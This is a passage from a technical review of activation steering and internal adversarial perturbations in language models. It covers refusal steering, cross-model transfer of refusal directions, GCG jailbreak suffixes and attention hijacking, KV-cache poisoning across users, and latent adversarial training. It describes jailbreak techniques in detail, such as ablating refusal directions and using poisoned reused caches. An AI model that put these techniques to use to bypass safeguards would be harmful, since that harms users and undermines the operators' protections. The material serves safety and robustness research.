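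One study applied difference-in-means directions in two ways. One adds a vector of fixed length, while the other, COAST, turns the residual vector to a chosen angle without changing its length. Steering for only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and better preserved general ability, though full steering was still stronger in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond a short prefix gave modest additional control but harmed general ability more.

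Zhu and Zhu found that a stronger push could make up for some of the loss from steering a shorter prefix, but strengthening full steering improved refusals little and substantially harmed general ability. This comparison changes the perturbation's total length as well as the number of tokens it covers. A strength of 0.1 over 100 tokens has the same total length as a strength of 1 at one token, because 0.1 × √100 = 1.

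Zhu and Zhu also derived how strong a single push must be to imitate many weaker ones in an attention head. Suppose a vector with strength λ is present at several positions, and a later token gives position i attention weight aᵢ. If the weights don't change, using the vector only at position j has the same effect on the head when its strength is

β = λ(Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ,

where the sum covers all the positions in the original perturbation.

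A perturbation of strength 0.1 at each of 128 positions has a total length of about 1.13. If a later token attends equally to all 128, perturbing only one of them requires a strength of 12.8 to have the same effect, about 11 times that total length. If one position receives half of the token's attention to the set, a strength of 0.2 there is enough. Perturbing a single position therefore requires less total length only if that position receives more than about 9% of the attention to the 128 positions.

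In a test on OLMo 3 7B with 100 examples, the predicted strength gave the closest average match among the strengths tested. But the formula holds the later token's own representation fixed, so it omits the effect of adding the vector directly to each answer token as the model processes it, which full steering also does. Matching one head's output therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way.

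On the refusal task, steering one token may be enough because it changes the first word of the response. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, steering the final prompt position makes the model write "Sorry", and the model then continues with a refusal without further steering. If the first word accounts for most of the effect, forcing an unsteered model to begin with "Sorry" should work nearly as well. Forcing the word would leave the prompt's cached keys and values unchanged, so this comparison would also show how much altering them contributes.

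Early steering also affected the format of final answers after the model had worked through a maths problem. The first answer token seems less likely to explain this, but the intermediate text could still carry the effect forward. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't distinguish this explanation from a lasting change in the model's internal state.

It is uncertain how much better short prefixes are than full steering, because the tests used only four strengths for added vectors (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of the residual vector). The best strength for full steering might lie between these values, such as at 0.3. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tried schedules that reduced or adapted the strength during the answer. Some gave more control, but none consistently beat short prefixes on both control and general ability.

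### The case for steering every position

Chen, Dong and Xie argue that steering should apply to every token, including the whole prompt. They compare steering to an adapter, a small set of weights that developers add to a model to change its behaviour, and adapters normally process every token.

The analogy with adapters is weaker than it looks, because developers train an adapter while it acts on every token, so training can correct for its combined effects. Chen, Dong and Xie instead compute steering directions from the residual stream at the position just before the answer. This procedure doesn't ensure that the same directions work for earlier prompt tokens or later answer tokens.

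However, they do have experimental support. On 12 models with additional protection against jailbreaks, they compared steering every token with steering only the answer tokens. Steering the prompt tokens as well raised the average harmfulness score by about 15 points, to 44 out of 100. These experiments used steering vectors to attack the models, whereas Zhu and Zhu's safety task pushed models towards refusal.

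Most of the 15-point gain could come from the final prompt token. If answer-only steering leaves out that position, the model chooses its first word before any steering takes effect, and it may begin a refusal that later steering then has to reverse. The comparison has no condition that steers only the final prompt position and the answer tokens, so it doesn't show that every prompt position matters.

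Steering a single token often worked well in Zhu and Zhu's tests, which is evidence against a general rule that steering must cover every position. But even their full steering left the earlier prompt tokens unchanged, so they did not test the condition that Chen, Dong and Xie recommend. Zhu and Zhu's safety task may also favour brief steering, because a model can finish a refusal in a sentence. An attack that seeks a long harmful answer may need to stop the model from returning to a refusal halfway through.

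Chen, Dong and Xie found especially large gains from all-token steering on models protected by Circuit Breaker and RepBend, two defences that alter the internal representations of prompt tokens during training. They suggest that if steering covers only the answer, the model still relies on those altered representations. Steering only the final prompt position could have the same problem, because answer tokens would still attend to the unsteered keys and values of earlier prompt tokens.

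## Does a perturbation carry over to other prompts, positions and models?

A single perturbation can work on many prompts if it is optimised to do so, but a vector copied unchanged into a different model usually has little effect. Steering vectors have worked in a second model after researchers converted them to its internal space. The evidence on moving optimised attacks between positions comes from text strings, so it is only a rough guide to internal perturbations.

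### From one prompt to another

A perturbation with a separate vector for each token is hard to reuse. If δ has ten vectors for a ten-token prompt, it has none for the eleventh token of a longer one. Even in another ten-token prompt, the vector found for "egg" might be added to a word with a different role in the sentence. A single vector fits a prompt of any length if it is shared by all positions or added only at the final prompt position.

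Perturbing text that every prompt shares also avoids the problem. Che and colleagues perturbed only the opening line shared by all their biology questions. They optimised the perturbation at layer 5 on 64 questions, using 600 forward and 600 backward passes, and could then apply it to any other question that followed the same line.

An optimised attack can carry over to new prompts within one model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attacked models with soft prompts, each a series of 80 optimised vectors placed in front of the prompt's own token vectors. A soft prompt adds new positions and leaves the existing vectors unchanged, but it resembles a perturbation of the residual stream entering the first block. The soft prompts made the attacked models more compliant on harmful requests not used in the optimisation, although the effect varied a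 lot between random seeds.

Both teams optimised universal attacks, so their results don't show how much strength an attacker gives up by using one δ for every prompt. For small perturbations, gradients give an estimate. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the attacker's loss on prompt i, measured at a site and position that every prompt has. With a separate δ for each of N prompts, the largest average change in the loss is

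ε(‖g₁‖ + … + ‖g_N‖)/N,

and with one shared δ it is

ε‖g₁ + … + g_N‖/N.

A single δ shared across prompts can never have a larger average effect than a separate δ for each prompt. With 64 prompts whose gradients all have the same length, the shared δ does equally well if the gradients all point the same way. If each pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 0.25, it achieves about 51% of the per-prompt effect, and if they are all at right angles, 12.5%. Measuring the gradients takes only one backward pass per prompt, but the estimate may not hold for larger perturbations, which would require a full search for both the shared δ and the per-prompt ones.

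### From one position to another

Steering vectors carry over between positions to some extent. Arditi and colleagues took their refusal vector from a single position, and it still worked when they added it at every position. But adding a vector everywhere doesn't show how well it works at any one new position.

The closest evidence for optimised attacks comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt. At each step, it uses gradients to find promising token swaps and keeps the best one it tests. The string usually goes at the end of the user's text, before the closing part of the chat template.

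*Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) optimised strings at either the start or the end of 100 harmful prompts, then tested each string in both places. The table gives attack success rates on the model used to optimise the strings. Under "Either place", a prompt counts as a success if the string worked at the start, the end or both.

| Model | Optimised at start, tested there | Same strings, either place | Optimised at end, tested there | Same strings, either place |
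|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Testing the string in a second place added between 0 and 16 percentage points to the total success rate. These gains don't measure how often the moved string succeeds by itself, because its successes on prompts where the original already worked add nothing to the total. A second attempt can also raise the total by luck if the model samples its answers or the judge is inconsistent. If two independent attempts each had a 71% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 92% of cases, more than the 80% for Mistral.

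The effect of position was clearer when the team tested strings on a different model. Strings optimised at the end of prompts on Llama 2 succeeded on 24% of prompts when placed at the end on Vicuna, and on 73% when success in either position counted. The moved strings must therefore have worked on at least 49% of prompts, over twice the rate at their original position. A second attempt alone would not explain this, because two independent attempts with a 24% success rate would succeed on only about 42% of prompts.

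Vicuna may simply be vulnerable to unusual text at the start of a prompt. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised strings on the four other models and tested them on Vicuna. Strings optimised and tested at the start succeeded at similar rates whichever model they came from, between 48% and 54%. Strings optimised and tested at the end succeeded only 15% to 25% of the time. Testing random strings at the start would show how much of the success depends on the optimised content.

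In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inserted strings between words as well as at the ends of the prompt. In a pilot on Llama 2 7B, they optimised a five-token string separately at every insertion point in 50 prompts. The end of the prompt never gave the lowest loss. This result isn't decisive, because the end is only one of many insertion points in each prompt. If a prompt has 16 equally good points, the end would be best in only about three of 50 prompts on average, and in none of them about 4% of the time.

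Their full method spreads the tokens over several points, favouring points that receive the most attention from the template tokens after the user's text. Across six models, the average attack success rate rose from 66.7% with ordinary GCG to 80.0%. The gain was 28 points on Llama 2 7B, but zero on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5. Because Jeong and colleagues optimised a new string for each set of points, these figures measure how useful the positions are, not whether a string optimised for one set of points still works at another.

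Moving a string is also different from moving an internal perturbation. When a string moves, the model recomputes its internal vectors in the new context. The string can attend to the whole request if it is at the end, but to none of it if it is at the start. An internal δ is a fixed vector that doesn't adapt to its new position. If it moves away from the final prompt position, it also loses its direct route to the first answer token, a route that a string in the user's text never had. A direct test would be to optimise δ at one position, add the same vector at each of the others, and compare its effect with that of a vector optimised there.

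### Why a raw vector fails in another model

The same numbers can mean different things in two models, even if their residual streams have the same width. Suppose a simple model computes its output as w·h, where h is an internal vector and w holds the output weights. A second model rotates both by the same matrix R, so it has Rh and Rw instead. Since rotations preserve dot products,

(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h,

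and the two models give the same output for every input. But adding δ to the internal vector changes the first model's output by w·δ and the second's by (Rw)·δ. Adding Rδ to the second model restores the original effect, because (Rw)·(Rδ) = w·δ.

Gupta and colleagues work out how badly the raw vector does when the rotation is random. They take the δ that has the largest effect on the first model for a given ε. In the second model, its effect is equally likely to go the right way or the wrong way, and for large widths H its average size relative to the original is about

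√(2/(πH)).

At a width of 4,096 this is about 1.2%. Transformers have a similar freedom, since one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weight matrices to compensate without changing the output. There is no particular reason to expect two separately trained models to end up with the same axes.

The team's experiments with optimised perturbations fit this account. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations of the images transferred between classifiers, but perturbations of internal layers mostly didn't, though those at the first layer they tried occasionally transferred in part. A larger ε strengthened the attack on the original network without helping it transfer, and optimising against up to seven networks at once didn't help either.

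They then copied soft prompts between language models of equal width, using eight models in three groups. The copied prompts almost never worked. They also report that internal attacks can transfer when two models' representations are already closely aligned.

This obstacle doesn't apply to text strings, which don't depend on a model's internal axes, but they don't always transfer either. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, strings optimised on other models succeeded for at most 1% of prompts on Llama 2 and 5% on Qwen2.5, even with two places to try.

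### Carrying a refusal direction to another model

To convert a vector, researchers can run two models on the same prompts and record an internal vector from each model for every prompt. Let the columns of X_A and X_B hold these paired vectors. One then looks for the rotation R that brings the first set as close as possible to the second, by minimising

‖RX_A − X_B‖, subject to RᵀR = I.

A direction u in model A then becomes Ru in model B. (The condition also allows reflections.) A general linear map is more flexible because it can stretch some directions and shrink others.

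Bosco and Srinivasan used a rotation to carry difference-in-means refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into three models that aren't pure transformers. They then removed the carried direction from the target model's activations, so a higher attack success rate means the model refused less often. As a control, they carried over a random direction and made it perpendicular to the target's own refusal direction.

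| Target model and site | Source | Nothing removed | Carried refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

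Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, so the carried-over directions worked about as well. The answers also stayed coherent. The evidence from RWKV-6 is weaker because removing a random direction also made the model fail to refuse in many cases.

Zamba2 combines recurrent Mamba layers with attention, and directions transferred from the same source model gave very different results at the Mamba and attention outputs. The gap may come from the site rather than from a poor transfer to the attention output. Removing a direction from one component's output doesn't stop other components from adding it to the residual stream, and Zamba2 has attention only at intervals among its Mamba layers. Adding Zamba2's own refusal directions as a defence cut attack success from 31.7% to 0.0% at the attention output and to 5.0% at the Mamba output, so the attention output can influence refusal.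 Removing Zamba2's own direction at each site would show whether the gap comes from the transfer or from the site.

Llama and Zamba2 also have different widths, 4,096 and 3,584, so the conversion to Zamba2 uses a rectangular version of the rotation. At least 512 dimensions of Llama's space still have no counterpart in Zamba2.

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the models share one representation of refusal, arguing that a rotation can't reshape a space to create a direction that isn't there. This argument is weaker than it looks, because for any two directions, some rotation turns one into the other. They fitted their rotation on harmful and harmless prompts, so it probably maps the difference between the two groups in one model onto the same difference in the other, whatever else the models share. The direction carried from Llama had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's own,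 so it is unsurprising that removing either has nearly the same effect.

They also carried over a classifier that detects harmful prompts, and it did well and badly on the same categories of harm as Falcon-Mamba's own classifier. But this would also happen if carrying the classifier over had made it a near-copy of Falcon-Mamba's. The classifier failed when they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts. That control would be stronger if they mismatched harmful prompts only with other harmful prompts, and harmless prompts only with other harmless ones, which would preserve the difference between the two groups.

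The rotation also required rescaling each dimension to a common spread first. Without this step, the direction carried over from Llama had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and the one from Mistral had 0.35. Removing these directions barely changed attack success. With no conversion at all, the source and target directions were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.01).

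The team also tested transformers as targets, using the flexible linear map. Removing the direction carried from Falcon-Mamba raised Llama's attack success rate from 2.5% to 79.0%, compared with 50.5% for Llama's own refusal direction. A model's own difference-in-means direction is therefore not always the most damaging one to remove. With the rotation, a direction carried from Falcon-Mamba to Mistral gave an attack success rate of 92.5%, but only 3.0% of the answers were coherent. These tests always paired a transformer with another architecture, so they don't measure transfer between transformers.

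Anyone who can fit such a map can already record the target's internal values on harmful and harmless prompts and compute its refusal direction directly from them. The carried direction is more useful when the target has few labelled prompts. When both directions were given the same small number of labelled prompts, the carried one detected 74.2% of prompts from an unfamiliar category of harm, compared with 62.8% for one computed in the target, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test did not measure steering.

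### Would a map work for optimised perturbations?

All the successful conversions described above used fixed directions. Gupta and colleagues optimised their soft prompts but copied them without a map. An optimised δ may be harder to convert than a refusal direction, because the fitted rotation is reliable only in directions in which the recorded vectors vary. With one vector from each of 1,000 prompts and a width of 4,096, the data leave at least 3,096 dimensions undetermined. A refusal direction computed from similar prompts lies mostly within the dimensions that the data determine, but a gradient search can put much of δ outside them.

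A universal δ might transfer to another model better than a per-prompt one, since it has to rely on something many prompts share. To test this, one could optimise both kinds in one transformer, transfer them to another with the same map, and compare the effect of each with that of a random vector of equal length.

A perturbation may transfer without a map between models fine-tuned from the same base, because they start with the same internal axes. Che and colleagues released 64 of the Llama-3-8B-Instruct variants they had tested. One could test for transfer by optimising δ on one of these and adding it unchanged to the others.

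## Which internal perturbations resemble the effects of real inputs?

Almost no internal perturbation gives a state that a prompt would produce exactly, but some have effects close to those of real text. The closest match found so far is to optimised suffixes, a kind of text attack that works mainly by changing the attention output at the template tokens after the user's message.

### Two limits on what text can reach

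Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token messages. In any one layer, they give at most that many reachable states (states that some text produces) at the final prompt position. A finite set of points has no volume in a 4,096-dimensional space, so a δ drawn from any continuous distribution gives an unreachable state with probability 1.

Computers round numbers, so the number of possible vectors is also finite. With 16 bits per entry, there are up to 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible vectors but fewer than 2³⁴⁰ messages of 20 tokens, so these messages can still reach only a tiny fraction of the vectors.

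Plain distance is a poor measure of how close a perturbed state comes to a reachable one, because the original state h is itself reachable and is never further away than the length of δ. A better measure is the ratio

min over prompts x′ of ‖h + δ − h(x′)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where h(x′) is the state that prompt x′ produces. A ratio of 1 means that no prompt comes closer than the original one, and 0 means that some prompt matches the perturbed state exactly. Nobody can try every prompt, so a search gives only an upper bound on the ratio.

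The second limit is that editing the text can't perturb the final prompt position alone. The token there belongs to the template, so the user can't change it. If the keys and values of all earlier tokens also stay the same in every layer, the final token enters the first block with the same vector as before, attends to the same keys and values, and produces the same output. That output is the input to the next block, so the final position stays the same through the last block.

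This argument rules out only the combination of the perturbed vector at the final token with the original prompt's keys and values. Another prompt might still produce that vector at the final token, but it would also change the keys and values that the answer tokens read.

The same reasoning applies to template tokens before the user's message. They attend only to each other, so their states are the same whatever the user writes. Likewise, a suffix comes after the request, so it can't change any internal state at the request's tokens.

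### What an adversarial suffix changes

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma-2 2B, each optimised for a single harmful request, and looked for the route by which a suffix affects the answer.

In 1,000 successful attacks, researchers blocked attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer. Blocking attention to the template tokens consistently made the attack fail. Blocking attention to other groups, such as the opening words of the answer, did so only occasionally.

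The template tokens appear to do more than determine the first word of the answer. Blocking the route stopped nearly every attack even when the answer was forced to begin with "Sure", and it defeated over 60% of the attacks for most suffixes when a full affirmative opening was already in place.

The team then tested whether this route alone is enough for an attack to succeed. They paired each of 300 failed attacks with a successful one on the same request, then copied the attention outputs at the template tokens in all layers from the successful run into the failed run. This made most of the failed attacks succeed. It helped slightly to also copy the outputs at the first few answer tokens.

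No text could produce the copied run, because its template tokens carry the effects of one prompt while its cache holds another. The run still reproduced most of the attacks, so a perturbation that no text can produce exactly can still have the effect of a real attack.

To measure how strongly a suffix acts on the final prompt position, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output a into the parts that come from different tokens. If s is the suffix's part, its share is

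(s · a) / ‖a‖².

The shares of all tokens sum to 1. For example, if a = (4, 0) and s = (3, 1), the suffix's share is 12/16, or 75%. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the share of other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the request's share shrank. Suffixes with a larger share also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The trend held even among attempts that the model refused.

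Such a strong takeover seems to be specific to GCG, so an internal perturbation that imitates it may not represent handwritten jailbreaks well. Most of the experiments used one small model, but a test of a defence used three models. The defence cut the top 1% of attention weights from the user's text to the template tokens by 90%. Attack success fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma-2 2B, 16% on Qwen2.5 1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B, and scores on a general-knowledge test fell by at most about one point.

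### The request can remain visible

If an attack mainly changes the template tokens, the request's own tokens may still reveal what the user asked for. Doda (2026) tested this in *Before the Last Token* with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors. Doda trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using only the final prompt position, then tested them on the same kind of harmful requests inside jailbreak text. The table gives the share of prompts the probes flagged.

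| Model | Harmless prompts on sensitive topics | Plain harmful requests | Same requests inside jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0% | 95.0% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 32.5% | 94.6% | 86.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 36.0% | 95.0% | 63.6% |

Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed prompts. The probes flagged all 279 when applied to the request's own tokens instead of the final token.

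The probes also flagged at least one token in every harmless prompt, which weakens that result. A second method gives better evidence by comparing the whole sequence of internal vectors across the user's text with typical sequences for plain harmful and plain harmless prompts. It caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreak prompts and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless ones. However, the method might be detecting the odd style of jailbreak text rather than the request inside it. Testing it on harmless requests placed in the same jailbreak text would show which.

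The missed jailbreaks also suggest that steering along the average difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts may imitate jailbreak text badly. Subtracting this difference-in-means vector moves the average state of harmful prompts onto the average state of harmless ones, but the missed jailbreaks end up somewhere else. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of their average difference from harmless prompts lies in the 64 directions that the probe uses, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would have about 1.6% there. The jailbreak text seems to move the final state in directions that a comparison of plain prompts doesn't reveal. However, Doda measured what the probes missed, not whether the models complied.

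### Different edits leave different traces

A perturbation might also imitate text changes other than jailbreaks. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) made six kinds of edit to 300 passages, including typos, synonyms, random words and shuffled tokens. Randomly replacing 30% of the words changed GPT-2's output about as much as randomly replacing 30% of the tokens, but the token edits made the text much less predictable to the model. Shuffling tokens, even at high rates, left the model's internal vectors relatively similar to the originals.

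Token replacements chosen by HotFlip, a method that uses gradients to find the most damaging swap, raised GPT-2's loss more than random replacements at the same positions. With up to 30% of tokens changed, the average loss per token rose from 3.9 to 8.5 with random replacements and to 11.0 with HotFlip. The HotFlip replacements also moved the internal vectors further from their original values.

A limit on δ based on typos or random edits would therefore exclude states that an attacker can reach with carefully chosen text. The internal comparison comes from GPT-2, which has no safety training, and the attack's only goal was to make the text unpredictable. Perturbation sizes may be quite different for attacks on refusals.

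### What text can imitate at each position and site

The table compares the position sets with the text edits that come closest to them.

| Positions perturbed | Closest text edit | What text can't reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Template tokens before the user's message | None | Any change at all |
| Every prompt token | Rewording the request, or adding text before it | The change at the opening template tokens |
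| Final prompt position only | Adding a suffix | A changed final state with an unchanged cache |
| Prompt and answer tokens | Any edit that alters the prompt's cache | The same push at every token, whatever the model has written |

Perturbing the request's own tokens resembles rewording the request more than adding a suffix, since a suffix does not change those tokens. To imitate a suffix, the natural place to perturb is the template tokens after the message, and perturbing all of them is closer to a suffix's effect than perturbing only the last.

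The injection site also affects how closely a perturbation resembles the effect of a real input. Earlier text can affect a template token only through attention, so in a real attack the attention output changes first and the MLP output changes in response. A δ added to the attention output follows this route, while a δ added to the MLP output lacks the attention change that would cause it in a real attack. Later blocks may not treat the two differently, however, because they receive only the summed residual stream.

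Changing a prompt's text changes a token's key and value together, and in later layers too, so no prompt has the same effect as editing only the values or only one layer of the cache. Multiplying keys by 100, as Kang and Kim did, probably gives them larger norms than any text could.

### When a push can stand in for an added token

Adding a word to a prompt gives later tokens one more key and value to attend to. Zhu and Zhu worked out when changing an existing token has exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a word. They consider one head in one layer, keep the later token's query q fixed, and leave out position encoding and normalisation.

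Let t be the last token of the original prompt and p a token added after it. Write a_t and a_p for their attention weights before the softmax divides by the total, and v_t and v_p for their values. The aim is to find a displacement r such that adding r to t's internal vector gives the same head output as adding p to the prompt. This works if the displaced token has

weight a_t + a_p and value (a_t v_t + a_p v_p) / (a_t + a_p),

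because it then contributes as much to the head's weighted average as the two tokens would together. Suppose t has weight 1 and value 0, p has weight 3 and value 1, and all other tokens have a total weight of 4 and value 0. Adding p gives an output of 3/8. Displacing t so that it has weight 4 and value 0.75 also gives 3/8.

The displacement that achieves this is

r = [a_p / (a_t + a_p)] (h_p − h_t) + cz,

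where h_t and h_p are the two tokens' internal vectors. The first term gives the right value. The vector z is one of the directions, described earlier, that change a key but not its value, and the number c is set to give the right weight. The theorem's one condition is that some such z changes the score that the query gives the token. This is easy to meet when a head maps 4,096 dimensions to 128, since at least 3,968 dimensions then leave the value unchanged. But the theorem sets no budget, and r may have to be long if the query responds only weakly to z.

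The same r also works for other queries, provided that they differ from q only in directions perpendicular to two key vectors: Δk, the difference between the keys of p and t, and k_r, the change that r makes to t's key. In a head of width 128, that leaves at least 126 dimensions in which the query can vary freely. For any other query, the error is at most the smaller of

D and D(2‖Δk‖ + ‖k_r‖)ρ / (4√dₖ),

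where D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, dₖ is the width of a key, and ρ is the query's distance from the nearest one that gives an exact match. If both key vectors have length 10 and dₖ is 128, the second expression exceeds D once ρ is above about 1.5. Beyond that point the bound guarantees nothing useful, since two averages of the same values can never differ by more than D.

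A second theorem covers several added tokens and several displaced ones, with the same r at each. Each extra token can add another direction in which the query must not change, so the match fails more easily. Zhu and Zhu checked this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention with position encoding and normalisation. The error grew with ρ and tended to grow with the number of tokens.

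The theorems cover only one layer and assume that its queries and context are fixed. In a real run, an early change alters both in every later layer. One could look for a separate displacement in each layer, but Zhu and Zhu don't show that this would match a prompt's effect on the whole model.

The theorems also start from text and find a perturbation, whereas judging whether a perturbation is realistic requires the reverse. Suppose δ moves a head's output from o to o*. A new token that receives a share w of the head's attention changes the output to (1 − w)o + wv, where v is its value. To match δ, it needs

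v = o + (o* − o)/w.

A token that receives 10% of the attention must have a value vector 10 units away from the old output to shift that output by 1 unit. Real tokens' value vectors are limited in range, so text can produce a large shift only by taking a large share of the attention. This may be one reason the suffixes that work on many requests dominate the template tokens so heavily.

Ordinary steering vectors may act a little like added text. Zhu and Zhu report that the displacements they construct from prompts correlate strongly with difference-in-means directions.

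### Can text reproduce a steered state?

One test is to steer a model, record the resulting internal states and search for text that produces them. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, Akar (2026) did this for two difference-in-means vectors, one that made models answer in German and one that made them less likely to refuse. Akar steered only the template tokens after the user's message, in four layers, then searched for a 20-token suffix that would give those tokens nearly the same states without steering.

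The table gives results for Gemma-2 2B, with 30 prompts for German and 22 for refusal.

| Outcome | Steering vector | Matching text suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is in German | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Answer has no stock refusal phrase | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge finds harmful compliance | 50.0% | 27.3% |

Text suffixes were almost as good at producing German answers as the steering vector they imitated. On three other small models, suffixes produced German answers at least 96% of the time. When used to suppress refusal, suffixes removed the usual refusal phrases but led to harmful compliance in only 6 of 22 cases, compared with 11 for the steering vector. With so few prompts, part of this gap could be chance.

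A better search might also narrow the gap. Doubling the number of search steps raised harmful compliance from 27.3% to 31.8% on Gemma-2 2B and from 40.9% to 54.5% on Qwen3-1.7B. A matching prompt may therefore exist even when a search fails to find one.

Closeness to the steered state did not reliably predict behaviour. In one set of runs, the final distance was about the same for German and for refusal, but German worked far better. A small ratio of the kind defined earlier would therefore need to be backed by a check of what the model writes.

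Akar also replaced the 20 tokens with 20 freely chosen vectors, similar to the soft prompts of Gupta and colleagues. When the target was weaker steering, this raised the share of German answers on Gemma-2 2B from 53.3% to 96.7%. But when Akar swapped each vector for the nearest real token, the model gave no German answers. Perturbing the model's input vectors is therefore not necessarily realistic, even though text enters the model at the same point.

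The last experiment did the reverse and built steering vectors from text. For each prompt, Akar measured how the German suffix changed the states at the template tokens, then removed the suffix and added that change as a vector. With these vectors, 50.0% of the answers were in German, compared with 86.7% with the suffixes. A single vector averaged over all 30 prompts gave 66.7%, or 80.0% at double strength.

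The effect may have been lost because the vector leaves out the suffix's own keys and values, which answer tokens can read. The second exact argument gives a reason to expect such a loss. But the method adds a vector in each of four layers, and the change measured in a later layer already includes effects passed on from earlier ones, so the steered states may have overshot the ones they were meant to copy. Replacing the states outright would avoid this and leave the missing keys and values as the main difference from a run with the real suffix.

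### When a server reuses stored keys and values

A prompt's cache can also depend on text from other prompts. To save time, some servers store the keys and values of a common document and reuse them whenever the document appears in another prompt, even after different text. The stored entries still depend on the text that preceded the document when they were first computed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *HIJACKKV* that this lets an attacker who can only submit text influence the answers other users get, even though none of the attacker's text appears in those users' prompts. They report an average success rate of 94% with a single attempt. The attack kept working when the server recomputed up to half of the reused entries.

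Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, describe the effect as a difference,

Δ = C_cond − C_plain,

where C_cond holds a passage's keys and values when other text comes before it, and C_plain holds them when the passage stands alone. In the terms used here, Δ is a perturbation of the KV cache that text alone has produced. Their own attack made models give a chosen wrong answer, or write code with a chosen fault, in up to 79% of cases. That figure overstates the effect of Δ, because the reused passage itself contains the chosen answer.

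An attacker can combine these keys and values with the later prompt if the server reuses them, but no user could do so if the server computes each prompt afresh. Whether a perturbation of the cache is realistic therefore depends on the software that runs the model as well as on the model, and an attacker without the weights may be able to cause changes like the direct edits Pustovit and others made.

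### Keeping an internal adversary realistic

Adam Jermyn, an AI safety researcher, warned that an adversary who can change a model's activations without limit will always win. If a model can copy out a rude sentence when asked, some internal state h* leads it to write that sentence. An adversary can start from any other prompt, with state h, and add δ = h* − h to reach h*. Training can't prevent this unless the model loses the ability to write the sentence at all.

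A budget of ε rules out such a swap if ε is smaller than the distance between the two states. It doesn't make the remaining perturbations realistic, because it sets the same size limit in every direction. Clipping values to their normal range, as Casper and colleagues do, removes some extreme states, but a vector can have every entry within that range and still be a combination that no text produces.

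*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) presents Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, a method meant to make models less sensitive to how a user words a request. The method alternates between optimising an internal perturbation that acts as a "latent continuous paraphrase" and training the model to do well despite it. On a benchmark of reworded instructions, the trained models' win rate on the worst wording rose by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

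The benchmark uses real wordings, so the gain is some evidence that the perturbations overlap with the changes rewording causes inside a model. The gain is small and is in the quality of ordinary answers, not refusals. Training against random perturbations of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on imitating paraphrases.

One could also compare δ with the internal changes that known attacks cause. This would involve recording those changes at the template tokens, finding the 64 directions that best describe them, and computing the share of δ's squared length that lies in those directions. In a model of width 4,096, this share would be about 1.6% for a random δ, so a much higher share would mean that δ resembles the recorded attacks. But an adversary restricted to perturbations with a high share would mostly rediscover known attacks, and Casper and colleagues perturb internal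 states in order to cover attacks that nobody has found yet.

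## Where should perturbations go in adversarial training?

Most latent adversarial training perturbs the residual stream, often only at prompt tokens, and models trained this way usually resist text attacks better. It is less clear how much the placement contributes, because studies with different placements also used different losses, training data and budgets.

### Two nested searches

Latent adversarial training alternates between an inner search for a harmful perturbation δ and an outer update of the weights. After each update the adversary has to search again, because a δ that worked on the old weights may not work on the new ones.

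In the version that Sheshadri and colleagues use, with y for the refusal and ỹ for the harmful answer, the adversary chooses δ to minimise

−log P(ỹ | h + δ) − log(1 − P(y | h + δ)),

and the weight update then lowers

−log P(y | h + δ) − log(1 − P(ỹ | h + δ)) + L,

where L measures how well the unperturbed model handles ordinary requests. Without L, the model could do well by refusing everything.

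If a model already refuses with probability 0.99, the first term of its loss is about 0.01, so further refusal training hardly changes the weights. If the adversary's perturbation δ lowers that probability to 0.2, the term rises to about 1.6 and the update is much larger.

Developers could instead train on the text attacks they want the model to resist, but finding them is slow. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), compare their method with R2D2, which trains on strings found by GCG. R2D2 needs about 2,570 forward and backward passes to make one attack, whereas ten steps of gradient search on the token embeddings take 20.

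### Which site?

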